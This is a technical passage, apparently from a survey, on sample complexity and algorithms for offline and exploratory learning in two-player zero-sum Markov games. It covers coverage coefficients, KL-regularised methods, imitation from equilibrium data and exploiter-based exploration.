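$$\text{duality gap} \;\le\; 2\beta\sum_{h=1}^H \mathbb{E}_{\mu^*,\nu'}\sqrt{\phi_h^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi_h} \;+\; 2\beta\sum_{h=1}^H \mathbb{E}_{\mu',\nu^*}\sqrt{\phi_h^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi_h} \;\le\; 4\beta R .$$

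$R$, the relative uncertainty from their lower bound, is the largest value that either sum of square roots can take when one player plays its equilibrium policy and the other plays any policy. In the tabular case, data on cells that no such pair of policies reaches don't enter $R$, so they don't affect the guarantee. The learned policies can also be much better than those that produced the data. If both players moved at random in the three-by-three game, each cell would have about $n/9$ samples, and the bound on the gap would still shrink as $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors.

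The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of order $\beta$, which is $c\,dH\sqrt{\log(2dnH/\delta)}$, where $c$ is an unspecified constant and $\delta$ is the failure probability. This factor is large. For a three-by-three matrix with a million random samples and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound on the gap is about $0.5\,c$, even though the average payoff in each cell would be accurate to a few thousandths.

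The theorem makes few assumptions about how the data were collected. The players may have changed their policies between episodes, or even chosen their actions adversarially, as long as rewards and next states followed the rules of the game. If the data cover the deviations in proportion to how often play visits them, the gap is of order $d^{3/2}H^2/\sqrt n$. For well-explored data, Zhong and colleagues state a bound of $dH^2/\sqrt n$, but its constant hides another factor of at least $\sqrt d$. This is because the constant depends on the smallest eigenvalue of the average of $\phi\phi^\top$, which cannot exceed $1/d$ when the features have length at most 1.

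### Sample counts when the states can be listed

Cui and Du treat games with few enough states to list, using observed frequencies instead of a linear fit. Up to logarithms, their better algorithm has a duality gap of at most order

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^*\,S\,A\,B\,H^3}{n}}, \qquad C^* = \min_{(\mu^*,\nu^*)}\;\max_{h,s,a,b,\mu,\nu}\;\max\left\{\frac{d_h^{\mu^*,\nu}(s,a,b)}{\sigma_h(s,a,b)},\;\frac{d_h^{\mu,\nu^*}(s,a,b)}{\sigma_h(s,a,b)}\right\}.$$

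Here $S$ is again the number of states, and $n$ is the number of recorded episodes. The coefficient $C^*$ compares $d_h$, how often a state and joint action occur at step $h$ under a unilateral deviation from an equilibrium, with $\sigma_h$, how often they occur in the data. If there are several equilibria, $C^*$ is based on the one the data cover best. The algorithm does not need $C^*$ as an input.

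With $S = 100$, five actions per player, $H = 10$ and $C^* = 50$, the formula gives 125 million episodes for a gap of 1, which is a tenth of the range of values. However, the theorem also requires at least $C^*SABH^4$ episodes, which is 1.25 billion here. The formula for a simpler version of the algorithm has $H^5$ in place of $H^3$. Cui and Du remove the extra factor of $H^2$ by setting aside part of the data for a reference value function and by basing the margins on observed variances.

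The dependence on $C^*$, $S$ and $H$ matches a single-agent lower bound. The factor $AB$ comes from mixed strategies. The margin of a cell shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n\sigma}$, and play visits the cell with probability $d \le C^*\sigma$. The average margin over one step of play is therefore at most about $\sqrt{C^*/n}\,\sum\sqrt d$. The sum is at most $\sqrt S$ if the players use one joint action in each state, but it can reach $\sqrt{SAB}$ if they mix over all joint actions. Turn-based games always have an equilibrium in pure strategies, and Cui and Du prove the bound for these games without the factor $AB$.

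Yan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games*, reduce $AB$ to $A+B$ for simultaneous moves. In the discounted game, they need about

$$\frac{C^*_{\text{clip}}\,S\,(A+B)}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}$$

samples to bring each player's loss below $\varepsilon$. A sample is now a single transition drawn independently from $\sigma$, not an episode, and $1/(1-\gamma)$ takes the place of $H$. Their algorithm, VI-LCB-Game, estimates the transition probabilities from the data and repeats the lower and upper backups until they settle. With margins that depend on observed variances, the pessimistic backups are still $\gamma$-contractions. A million samples at $\gamma = 0.9$ call for 153 rounds. The result holds for any accuracy, and the algorithm doesn't have to split the data. Yan and colleagues also prove a lower bound that matches it up to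 logarithms. They report that Cui and Du independently reached $C^*S(A+B)H^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes in a second paper, by computing margins for whole strategies instead of single cells.

Comparing $AB$ with $A+B$ alone is misleading, because $C^*$ is at least as large as the larger of $A$ and $B$. The clipped coefficient $C^*_{\text{clip}}$ corrects for this by capping each visit probability $d$ at $1/(S(A+B))$. Take a game with one state, 100 actions per player and a pure equilibrium. If the data are spread evenly over the 199 cells in the equilibrium's row or column, $C^*$ is 199, but the clipped coefficient is 0.995. The sample count is then $199/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring the dependence on the discount factor. If the data are spread evenly over all 10,000 cells, the clipped coefficient is 50 and the count is $10{,}000/\varepsilon^2$.

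So the number of samples needed scales with $A+B$ instead of $AB$ only if the dataset concentrates on deviations from the equilibrium. In the second case, 98 percent of the samples are useless, and the number needed is the same as for a generative sampler that queries every joint action equally often.

### General function classes

Pessimistic minimax value iteration needs a formula for its margin, and linear features supply one. Zhang, Bai and Jiang (2023), in *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation*, instead measure uncertainty by how much the functions that fit the data disagree. Take a pair of policies $\pi = (\mu,\nu)$. Its true $Q$ function equals the reward plus the discounted value of the next state under $\pi$. For each function $f$ in the class, the algorithm measures how badly $f$ violates this equation on the data:

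$$\mathcal E(f,\pi) = L(f,f,\pi) - \min_{g\in\mathcal F} L(g,f,\pi), \qquad L(g,f,\pi) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(g(s_i,a_i,b_i) - r_i - \gamma f(s'_i,\pi)\big)^2,$$

where $f(s',\pi)$ averages $f$ over the actions of $\pi$. The subtraction is necessary because random next states make $L$ positive even for the true $Q$ function.

The algorithm keeps every function whose violation is below a threshold. The highest and lowest values these functions give at the starting state are upper and lower estimates of the value of $\pi$. To score a candidate pair, the algorithm takes the highest upper estimate each player could reach by deviating and subtracts that player's lower estimate for the candidate pair. The larger of the two differences is the pair's score, and the algorithm outputs the pair with the smallest score. The method also works for games that have more than two players or are not zero-sum.

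For every pair under consideration, including all deviations, the class must nearly contain the pair's $Q$ function and the backup of each member under that pair. This is a demanding form of completeness, since fitted Q-iteration needs only the minimax backups. If both conditions hold exactly, the gain from deviating is at most of order

$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal F||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

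where $\Pi$ is the set of policy pairs with their deviations. The coefficient $C$ compares the average squared violation under unilateral deviations with the average under the data. It is never larger than the corresponding ratio of probabilities, and can be much smaller if the functions generalise well. Deviations count only if they belong to the chosen policy class, so a player with a richer class might still gain more.

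Zhang and colleagues also prove a finer bound that does not require equally good data on all deviations. Consider a matrix with rows $(0.5, 0.75, 0.75)$, $(0.25, 0, 0)$ and $(0.25, 0, 0)$, whose equilibrium is the top left cell. Either player loses 0.25 by deviating alone, so rough estimates are enough to rule deviations out. Suppose 90 percent of the samples fall on the equilibrium cell and 0.1 percent on each deviation. For an accuracy of 0.01, the bound based on unilateral coverage requires about 10 million samples and the finer bound about 11,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The data must still include every deviation, but only often enough to show that it is worse than the equilibrium action.

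The algorithm requires too much computation to be practical because it builds a separate set of functions for every policy pair and every deviation. With 20 states and two actions per player, there are about $10^{12}$ pairs of deterministic policies. The sample bound depends only on the logarithm of that number, about 28, so the data requirement stays moderate. Zhang and colleagues present their results as information-theoretic, meaning they address how much data is enough and leave open how to compute the answer.

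### KL regularisation instead of margins

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization*, leave out the margins and change the game instead. Each player has a fixed reference policy, and pays a penalty for departing from it. In a single matrix game, the payoff becomes

$$\mu M\nu \;-\; \frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}}) \;+\; \frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\nu_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p_a\log\frac{p_a}{q_a}.$$

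A small $\eta$ means a heavy penalty. Developers use the same kind of penalty to keep language models close to their original behaviour when training them on human feedback.

The first algorithm, ROSE, is finite-horizon fitted Q-iteration with these regularised matrix games in place of the ordinary ones. The maximiser's best response in such a game gives each action a probability proportional to $\mu_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{\eta q(a)}$, where $q(a)$ is the action's estimated payoff. An action that the reference policy never takes therefore gets probability zero, however high its estimated payoff. For well-chosen reference policies, this partly replaces a margin.

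Under unilateral coverage, Chen and colleagues state a bound on the duality gap of order

$$\frac{\eta\,H^5\,C\,\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The other results in this section have errors of order $1/\sqrt n$, so reducing the error to a tenth requires a hundred times the data, compared with ten times at a rate of $1/n$. The rate is faster here because the regularised payoff is strictly curved around each player's best response. An error $e$ in the $Q$ estimate moves the policies by about $\eta e$, and near the top of a smooth curve a displacement of that size lowers the payoff by only about $\eta e^2$. Since $e$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, the loss shrinks as $1/n$.

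This rate is for the regularised game, and coverage is also relative to the regularised equilibrium. The difference from the original game can be large. For the matrix with rows $(3,0)$ and $(1,2)$, the original equilibrium plays row one with probability 0.25 and column one with probability 0.5. With uniform reference policies and $\eta = 1$, these probabilities become about 0.378 and 0.375 in the regularised equilibrium. The regularised equilibrium has a gap of zero in the regularised game but 0.38 in the original game.

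A larger $\eta$ brings the two games closer together. If the reference policies give every action a probability of at least $\alpha$, the original gap exceeds the regularised one by at most $2H\log(1/\alpha)/\eta$. But the statistical error in the bound grows in proportion to $\eta$. An $\eta$ of order $\sqrt n$ balances the two errors, and their total is then of order $1/\sqrt n$ again, so this argument gives no faster rate for the original game.

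The theorem also has a side condition that makes it much weaker than it appears. With $\alpha$ now the smallest positive probability in the reference policies, it requires

$$\eta \;\le\; \frac{1}{4H^2\big(1+\eta^{-1}\log(1/\alpha)\big)}, \qquad\text{which is the same as}\qquad \eta + \log\frac1\alpha \;\le\; \frac{1}{4H^2}.$$

The right-hand side is at most 0.25. If a reference policy mixes two actions anywhere, $\alpha$ is at most 1/2 and $\log(1/\alpha)$ is at least 0.69, so no $\eta$ satisfies the condition. If the reference policies never mix, then $\alpha = 1$ and a small $\eta$ satisfies it. But any deviation from them then has an infinite penalty, so the regularised equilibrium is the reference pair itself, which a learner can output without any data. The theorem as stated therefore covers only games in which there is nothing to learn.

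The idea behind the fast rate may still be right. The proof uses the condition to show that replacing one policy with another changes the probabilities of later states by at most a factor of $e$. Without the condition, the same steps would probably give a factor exponential in $H^2$, so the rate would still be $1/n$ but with a very large constant.

The second algorithm, SOS-MD, replaces the exact solution of each regularised matrix game with self-play. The regressions stay the same. At each state, both players start from their reference policies and play $T$ rounds against each other. In round $t$, the maximiser computes the estimated payoff $q_t(a)$ of each of its actions against the minimiser's current policy and updates

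$$\mu_{t+1}(a) \;\propto\; \mu_t(a)^{1-\lambda_t}\,\mu_{\text{ref}}(a)^{\lambda_t}\,e^{\lambda_t\eta\,q_t(a)}, \qquad \lambda_t = \frac{2}{t+2}.$$

The minimiser does the same with the sign of the payoff reversed. Each new policy lies between the previous policy and the regularised best response, and the changes become smaller over time. The algorithm uses the policies from the last round, whereas many self-play methods have to average over all rounds. Stopping after $T$ rounds adds an error of order $\eta H^4/\sqrt T$ to the bound, so keeping the total at order $1/n$ requires a number of rounds proportional to $n^2$. The guarantee has the same side condition as ROSE's.

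### Learning from equilibrium players

Some datasets record experts playing an equilibrium but contain no rewards. The obvious method is behaviour cloning, which copies how often each player chose each action in each state. It can fail even with unlimited data. Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, prove this with a three-state game. The minimiser first chooses between a state where nobody earns anything and one where the players play a matrix game worth 1 to the maximiser. An equilibrium minimiser avoids the matrix game, so the data never show how the maximiser should play it. A learner can therefore copy everything in the data and still produce a maximiser that plays the matrix game badly, which an opponent can exploit by moving to that state.

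An opponent may gain from that move against the copy, though no sensible opponent would make it against the expert. The data therefore have to cover every state that play can reach when one player follows the expert and the other plays a best response to any policy. Freihaut and colleagues measure this by a coefficient $C_{\max}$, the largest ratio of such a state's probability under that play to its probability in the data. They prove that any method that learns only from the data needs on the order of $C_{\max}/\varepsilon^2$ samples in the worst case. Behaviour cloning needs at most about $H^4SA_{\max}C_{\max}^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $A_{\max}$ is the larger of $A$ and $B$. The requirement is close to unilateral coverage of states, and data from experts who play only their equilibrium often fail to meet it.

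A learner needs no coverage assumption if it can play the game and ask what the expert would do in the states the learner reaches. MAIL-WARM, an algorithm by Freihaut and colleagues, first learns how to reach each state and then queries the expert there. It needs about $H^7S^3A_{\max}^3/\varepsilon^2$ queries, whereas the best earlier bound grew as $1/\varepsilon^8$. With ten steps, 100 states, five actions and $\varepsilon = 1$, that is still more than $10^{15}$ queries, so the improvement is in how the bound scales with $\varepsilon$.

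*Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) extends both results to games with a linear structure. For behaviour cloning, it measures coverage by features instead of states. An unseen state does less harm if its features resemble those of states in the data, so the new coefficient can be small even where $C_{\max}$ is infinite. The coefficient is smallest when the features are the same everywhere, but such features can describe only games in which the next state doesn't depend on the players' actions. The interactive version again needs no coverage coefficient, and its number of queries depends on the number of features instead of the number of states.

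### Checking coverage without knowing the equilibrium

Nobody can compute $C^*$ from a dataset, because its definition involves the equilibrium the learner is trying to find. If the states and actions are known, one can check for uniform coverage by counting how often each combination of them appears. Unilateral coverage may hold even when that check fails, but the counts alone don't show which combinations it requires.

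The pessimistic algorithms offer an indirect check. As long as the margins are valid, $\underline V_1(s_1)$ is at most what $\hat\mu$ secures against a best response, and $\overline V_1(s_1)$ is at least what $\hat\nu$ concedes to one. This holds whatever the coverage, since a cell without data simply gets the widest possible margin. Hence

$$\text{duality gap of } (\hat\mu,\hat\nu) \;\le\; \overline V_1(s_1) - \underline V_1(s_1),$$

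and the learner can compute the right-hand side. Under unilateral coverage, the proof of Cui and Du shows that this difference shrinks as the data grow. A small difference therefore certifies the policies, and anyone who only wants a good pair of policies then has no need to know whether coverage held.

Cui and Du's two one-step games, which differ only in one cell that is missing from the data, illustrate the check. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and plenty of data on the other three cells, the lower matrix is game 1, with value 0.25, and the upper matrix is game 2, with value 0.75. The algorithm takes row one from the lower matrix and column two from the upper matrix, and computes a bound of 0.5. This pair's true gap is also 0.5 in both games, so the check is correct to indicate that something is missing. But pessimism does not give the best possible policies here, because the gap would be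 only 0.25 in both games if both players mixed their two actions equally.

A large difference is harder to interpret, since the cause can be either a missing deviation or margins that are too wide. In the simpler algorithm of Cui and Du, the margin of a cell with $N$ samples is $4H\sqrt{\log(HSAB/\delta)/N}$. With 100 states, five actions per player, ten steps and $\delta = 0.01$, reducing one margin to 0.1 takes about 2.4 million samples of one joint action in one state at one step. Most real datasets would fail this check even if their coverage were good.

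With function approximation, the check also depends on the function class. The gap that Zhang and colleagues estimate bounds the true gap within their policy class, up to approximation error, but only if the function class nearly contains the required $Q$ functions and backups. If it doesn't, the algorithm may discard the true $Q$ function and output a small estimated gap for a bad pair of policies.

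## Proofs for learners that must explore

A learner with a fixed dataset cannot narrow a wide gap between its upper and lower value estimates, but a learner that plays the game can collect the missing data. To do so, it must reach the states where data is missing by playing from $s_1$, and in games like the ten-stage one, random play almost never gets far enough.

An optimistic learner explores by adding an uncertainty bonus to its value estimates, which makes whatever it has rarely tried look attractive. Either the choice is as good as it looked, or the learner collects data that shrink the bonus. Having two players complicates this, because an unexplored joint action must have a high estimated value for the maximiser and a low one for the minimiser at the same time.

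### Optimistic minimax value iteration

In 2020 Xie and colleagues gave the first algorithm that provably explores zero-sum Markov games efficiently with function approximation. In their main setting, one program controls both players. They call this setting "offline", although it has no fixed dataset. Rewards lie between $-1$ and $1$, and rewards and transitions are linear in $d$ known features $\phi(s,a,b)$.

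The regressions and the margin $\beta\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi}$ are the same as in pessimistic minimax value iteration, which Zhong and colleagues published two years later. The players swap estimates, so the maximiser now acts on the upper estimate $\overline Q_h$ and the minimiser on the lower estimate $\underline Q_h$. $K$ now counts episodes. Before each episode, the learner recomputes both estimates from the data of all earlier episodes, working backwards from step $H$. In each state it needs, it picks a joint distribution $\pi$ over the two players' actions and sets $\overline V_h(s)$ and $\underline V_h(s)$ to the averages of $\overline Q_h$ and $\underline Q_h$ under $\pi$. During the episode, it draws both players' actions from $\pi$.

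The difficulty is in choosing $\pi$. A pessimistic learner can solve one zero-sum matrix game for each player separately, because it doesn't have to learn anything from the resulting play. An exploring learner only finds out about the joint actions it plays. Suppose it let the maximiser play its equilibrium strategy in the upper matrix, and the minimiser its equilibrium strategy in the lower one. Take a one-step game with payoffs between 0 and 1 and true rows $(0.5, 0)$ and $(0.5, 1)$, and suppose the learner knows every cell except row one, column two:

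$$\text{upper: } \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 1 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{lower: } \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the upper matrix, both rows guarantee 0.5, so the maximiser may choose row one. In the lower matrix, the minimiser's only equilibrium strategy is column one. The players then choose row one and column one forever. The upper and lower estimates agree on that cell, so they give no indication that anything is missing. But if the minimiser switched to column two, row one would yield 0, so the duality gap is 0.5.

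To avoid this, each player has to respond to what the other will actually do. In the matrix game where the maximiser wants a high upper estimate and the minimiser wants a low lower estimate, row one and column one are not an equilibrium, because the minimiser expects to gain 0.5 by switching to column two. So if the maximiser chooses row one, the minimiser tries column two, the learner discovers the payoff of 0, and the maximiser moves to row two. The matrix game is general-sum because the two estimates differ, even though the Markov game is zero-sum. The difficulty disappears in turn-based games, because only one player chooses an action in each state.

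### Why a coarse correlated equilibrium is enough

Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum matrix game is PPAD-complete, and the learner would have to do it at many states. Xie and colleagues noticed that a coarse correlated equilibrium is sufficient. Its defining conditions are linear in the joint probabilities, so a linear program with $AB$ unknowns can find one.

Let $\mu$ and $\nu$ be the two players' marginals of $\pi$, that is, the policies they would follow if each drew its own action from $\pi$ independently. Let $Q_h^{\dagger,\nu}$ be the true values when the minimiser follows $\nu$ from the next step on and the maximiser plays a best response. Then

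$$\overline V_h(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,\overline Q_h(s,a,b) \;\ge\; \max_{a'}\, \mathbb{E}_{b\sim\nu}\,\overline Q_h(s,a',b) \;\ge\; \max_{a'}\, \mathbb{E}_{b\sim\nu}\, Q_h^{\dagger,\nu}(s,a',b) = V_h^{\dagger,\nu}(s).$$

The first inequality is the definition of a coarse correlated equilibrium, which says that the maximiser can't gain by committing to a fixed action $a'$. The second holds because the bonus keeps $\overline Q_h$ above the true values, by induction from the last step. The same argument for the minimiser puts $\underline V_h$ below $V_h^{\mu,\dagger}$, and so

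$$V_1^{\dagger,\nu}(s_1) - V_1^{\mu,\dagger}(s_1) \;\le\; \overline V_1(s_1) - \underline V_1(s_1).$$

The right-hand side depends on how uncertain the estimates are along the play the learner is about to carry out. If it is small, the marginals are close to an equilibrium; otherwise, the next episode is likely to visit poorly known situations and make the estimates there more precise. The learner can compute this difference, so at the end it outputs the marginals from the episode where the difference was smallest.

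### Rounding the estimates

Because the learner reuses its data, the proof has to cover every upper and lower value function the algorithm might produce. The standard way is to make a finite list of functions such that every possible one is close to a member of the list. This works for zero-sum matrix games, whose values are stable under small changes in the entries. Coarse correlated equilibria have no such stability. Xie and colleagues give an example, here with specific numbers:

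$$\text{game 1: } \begin{pmatrix} 1.01,\,-1.01 & 0.01,\,-1 \\ 1,\,-0.01 & 0,\,0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{game 2: } \begin{pmatrix} 0.99,\,-0.99 & -0.01,\,-1 \\ 1,\,0.01 & 0,\,0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The maximiser wants the first number in a cell to be high, and the minimiser wants the second to be low. The two games differ by at most 0.02 in any entry. In game 1, row one is better for the maximiser in both columns, so the maximiser plays it. The minimiser replies with column one, and the maximiser's value is 1.01. In game 2, row two is better for the maximiser in both columns, the minimiser replies with column two, and the maximiser's value is 0.

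The equilibrium of game 1 is nevertheless almost an equilibrium of game 2, since neither player gains more than 0.01 by deviating. The algorithm uses this fact by rounding the parameters of its estimates to a fine grid, finding an equilibrium for the rounded estimates, and applying it to the original ones. There are only finitely many rounded games, so the proof can cover them all. Rounding takes about $d^2$ operations and adds at most $8/K$ to the bound on the duality gap. Xie and colleagues leave open whether a better proof could avoid rounding.

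### How much play is needed

The bonuses limit how often play can surprise the learner. In a table, the bonus of a cell that the learner has visited $N$ times is $\beta/\sqrt{1+N}$, so the first visits account for most of the uncertainty. With linear features, the sum of $\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi}$ over $K$ episodes is at most about $\sqrt{dK}$ at each step, up to logarithms, whatever the players do. There are $H$ steps, and $\beta$ is of order $dH$. With $T = KH$ for the total number of steps, Xie and colleagues obtain

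$$\sum_{k=1}^K \text{duality gap in episode } k \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{d^3H^3T},$$

again up to logarithms. For a gap of $\varepsilon$, about $d^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are therefore enough. With ten steps, 50 features and $\varepsilon = 1$, in a game whose values lie between $-10$ and $10$, that is 1.25 billion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The numbers of states and actions don't appear in the bound. Lower bounds for two special cases, single-agent problems with tables and one-step problems with linear rewards, show that the dependence on $d$ and $H$ could improve by at most factors of $\sqrt{d}$ and $\sqrt{H}$. The bound is poor for games with few enough states to list. A table for 100 states and five actions per player needs 2,500 features, which makes $d^3$ about 16 billion.

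The running time is polynomial, but the learner has to recompute its targets at every recorded state before each new episode. Over 10,000 episodes of ten steps, it solves about 450 million linear programs. The pessimistic algorithm solves about 180,000 for a dataset of the same size.

Xie and colleagues also treat a learner that controls only the maximising player and faces an arbitrary opponent. This learner keeps only the upper estimates and solves a zero-sum matrix game in each state, so it needs neither correlated play nor rounding. Its total shortfall from the equilibrium value has the same bound.

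### Optimistic closure

In each cell of the matrix, the upper estimate is roughly the highest value that any function consistent with the data gives to that cell, and the function that gives the highest value may differ between cells. This is harmless in a linear game because the backup of any function is linear in the features. In general, the combined function may lie outside the function class, and the class may contain no function close to its backup.

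Jin, Liu and Yu (2021), in *The Power of Exploiter*, call the missing property optimistic closure, which requires the class to contain the cell-by-cell maximum and minimum of the functions consistent with the data. If it doesn't, the learner could try to pick one function as its upper estimate, another as its lower estimate, and a policy for each player. The previous argument then works only if no player can do better by deviating under any function consistent with the data.

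Jin and colleagues show with rock-paper-scissors that this can be impossible. A win is worth 1 and a loss $-1$. Besides the true payoffs, the data are consistent with six alternatives, each of which makes one win worth 1.1 or one loss worth $-1.1$. The optimistic maximiser chooses the alternative and move that together give the highest payoff against the minimiser's mixture. It would mix two moves only if both gave that payoff under the same alternative. But each alternative improves at most one of the maximiser's moves, so when two moves tie under one alternative, another alternative gives a higher payoff. The maximiser therefore never mixes, and for the same reason neither does the minimiser. Since rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium without mixing, there is no solution. A matrix in which all three wins are worth 1.1 would solve the maximiser's problem, but the class doesn't contain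 it.

The counterexample applies only to players who randomise independently. Suppose they coordinate instead, playing rock against scissors, scissors against rock, and paper against paper with probability 1/3 each. Let the upper estimate be the alternative that values the maximiser's win with rock at 1.1, and the lower estimate the one that values its loss with scissors at $-1.1$. The upper value is then about 0.033 and the lower value about $-0.033$, and no deviation looks better to either player under any of the alternatives. So the example doesn't rule out algorithms with correlated play, such as that of Xie and colleagues. But without optimistic closure, their argument doesn't guarantee that a solution exists.

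### A main player and an exploiter

Jin and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the players differently. Their algorithm, Golf_with_Exploiter, learns a policy for one player, the main player, while the other, the exploiter, only looks for the main player's weaknesses. The idea comes from AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. To obtain policies for both sides, one runs the algorithm twice with the roles swapped.

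If the main player is the maximiser, the learner keeps a confidence set of functions $f$ that fit the data almost as well as possible. At every step $h$, they have to satisfy

$$\sum_i \big(f_h(s_i,a_i,b_i) - y_i\big)^2 \;\le\; \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \sum_i \big(g(s_i,a_i,b_i) - y_i\big)^2 + \tau, \qquad y_i = r_i + \mathrm{val}\, f_{h+1}(s'_i,\cdot,\cdot),$$

where $\mathcal{G}$ is an auxiliary function class and $\tau$ a tolerance. Fitted Q-iteration keeps only the best fit at each step. The tolerance ensures that, with high probability, the true function $Q^*$ stays in the set. Each episode then has four parts:

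1. The learner picks the function in the confidence set with the highest value at $s_1$. The main player's policy $\mu$ is the equilibrium policy of that function.
2. It builds a second confidence set for the values of $\mu$ against a best response. The only change is that the targets use the minimiser's best reply to $\mu$ instead of the equilibrium value. It picks the function with the lowest value at $s_1$, and the exploiter plays the best reply according to that function.
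3. If the highest and lowest values differ by less than a chosen threshold, the learner stops and returns $\mu$.
4. Otherwise it plays the two policies against each other and adds the episode to the data.

The first value is at least $V^*(s_1)$ and the second is at most $V^{\mu,\dagger}(s_1)$, so their difference bounds the main player's loss. The algorithm is optimistic only about two values at the starting state, so it doesn't need a single function that is highest in every cell. In the one-step game where the players got stuck, the main player may still choose row one, but the exploiter then tries column two.

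The algorithm needs strong assumptions about the function classes. The main class must contain $Q^*$ and, for every policy $\mu$ that the main player might adopt, the values of $\mu$ against a best response. The auxiliary class must contain the backup $T_\mu f$ for every such $\mu$ and every $f$ in the main class. Linear games satisfy these conditions automatically.

In a linear game with a total reward of at most 1, Jin and colleagues prove a bound of about $d^2H^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. This is a factor of $d$ smaller than the bound of Xie and colleagues, which is $d^3H^2/\varepsilon^2$ on the same scale. With ten steps, 50 features and an accuracy of 0.1, the bound falls from 1.25 billion to 25 million episodes for each player, ignoring constants and logarithms.

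The saving in data requires much more computation. Searching a confidence set for the function with the highest or lowest starting value is not computationally efficient in general, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge. The hardness results from 3-SAT show that some problems with few features probably have no efficient algorithm, whatever method of exploration is used. In linear games, the algorithm of Xie and colleagues is still the more practical of the two.

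### What takes the place of well-explored data

In place of an assumption about the data, Jin and colleagues assume that a certain dimension of the problem is small. It measures how many times the learner can meet something new. The relevant functions are the Bellman residuals $g = f_h - T_\mu f_{h+1}$, for $f$ in the class and $\mu$ any policy the main player might adopt. A situation is a distribution over states and joint actions, such as the distribution that a pair of policies produces at step $h$. A situation $p$ is new, relative to earlier situations $p_1,\ldots,p_m$, if for some residual $g$

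$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^m \big(\mathbb{E}_{p_i}\, g\big)^2} \;\le\; \varepsilon \qquad\text{but}\qquad \big|\mathbb{E}_{p}\, g\big| > \varepsilon.$$

In other words, an error that was invisible in all the earlier situations shows up in this one. The multi-agent Bellman-Eluder dimension, written $D$ here, is essentially the length of the longest sequence in which every situation is new. It is at most about $SAB$ for a table and about $d$ for linear features. The number of episodes needed is about

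$$\frac{H^2 D \log\big(|\mathcal{F}||\mathcal{G}|\big)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The dimension $D$ can be enormous even if the function class is small. In the tree from Chen and Jiang's lower bound, every leaf is a new situation, so $D$ is about as large as the number of leaves.

No dataset covers that tree well either, which suggests that exploration and coverage are connected. Suppose there is a distribution $\sigma$ such that, at a given step, no pair of policies makes any state and joint action $x$ more than $C$ times as likely as $\sigma$ does. The learner needn't know $\sigma$ or have any data from it. Call $x$ underexplored as long as the expected number of past visits to it is below $C\sigma(x)$. One episode adds at most $C\sigma(x)$ to that number, so $x$ receives fewer than $2C\sigma(x)$ expected visits before it stops being underexplored. Summing over all $x$, the expected number of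 visits to underexplored states and joint actions at that step is below $2C$ for the entire run. Once $x$ is no longer underexplored, the learner's past play covers it, whichever policies are played next.

Tengyang Xie, Foster and co-authors proved in 2022 that a single agent with a Bellman-complete class can explore with a moderate number of samples if such a distribution exists. The same argument should carry over to Golf_with_Exploiter, because that part of its proof depends only on the distributions that the two played policies produce.

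Exploration thus replaces the assumption that the data cover the game with the assumption that some data could, which can be far weaker. In the ten-stage game, random play covers the last state very poorly, but other data could cover every state well. Good data also exist for games in which many camera images show only a few hidden locations. Jin and colleagues reach a matching result for these games, where a variant of their dimension roughly equals the number of hidden locations. Their sample count includes the product of this dimension and the number of joint actions.

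### Sampling a value function at random

In *A Self-Play Posterior Sampling Algorithm for Zero-Sum Markov Games*, Xiong, Zhong and colleagues (2022) credit the unequal treatment of the players both to Jin and colleagues and to Huang and colleagues, whose work dates from the same year as Jin's. They write that Huang and colleagues' method also keeps a confidence set, makes the same kind of realizability and completeness assumptions, and is not computationally tractable either.

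Xiong and colleagues keep the two roles but replace the confidence set with a probability distribution that favours functions that fit the data better. Before each episode, the main player draws a function at random from this distribution and adopts its equilibrium policy. A second agent, the booster, takes the exploiter's role. They sample functions because experiments with single agents suggest that choosing the most favourable function consistent with the data can be much too optimistic in typical problems.

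Random draws alone may not explore enough, so the prior distribution favours optimistic functions. It multiplies the weight of each function $f$ by $e^{\lambda V_f(s_1)}$, where $V_f(s_1)$ is the value that $f$ gives to the starting state. With $\lambda = 10$, this multiplier is about seven times larger for a function with $V_f(s_1) = 0.6$ than for one with $V_f(s_1) = 0.4$. Value-incentivised methods build a similar preference for high values into the fit instead of a prior.

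The main player's total loss grows as the square root of the number of episodes, as it does with a confidence set. The proof replaces the dimension with a related quantity, the decoupling coefficient, which limits how large errors in new play can be relative to errors on past data. It therefore also requires an assumption about the game and the function class, but none about a dataset or a sampler. Xiong and colleagues point out that drawing from the distribution may be computationally hard.

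### Opponents outside the learner's control

A learner that controls only one player can still aim for the equilibrium value, and Golf_with_Exploiter achieves it when the real opponent replaces the exploiter. The learner may not find an equilibrium policy, because a weak opponent may never punish its mistakes.

The equilibrium value is also a modest target against a weak opponent. If the opponent in rock-paper-scissors always plays rock, a learner that averages 0 per game has reached the equilibrium value, although always playing paper would have earned 1 per game. Zhan, Lee and Yang (2022), in *Decentralized Optimistic Hyperpolicy Mirror Descent*, use the harder standard of the best fixed policy in hindsight. Because of an earlier hardness result for this standard, they assume that the learner sees the opponent's policy after each episode.

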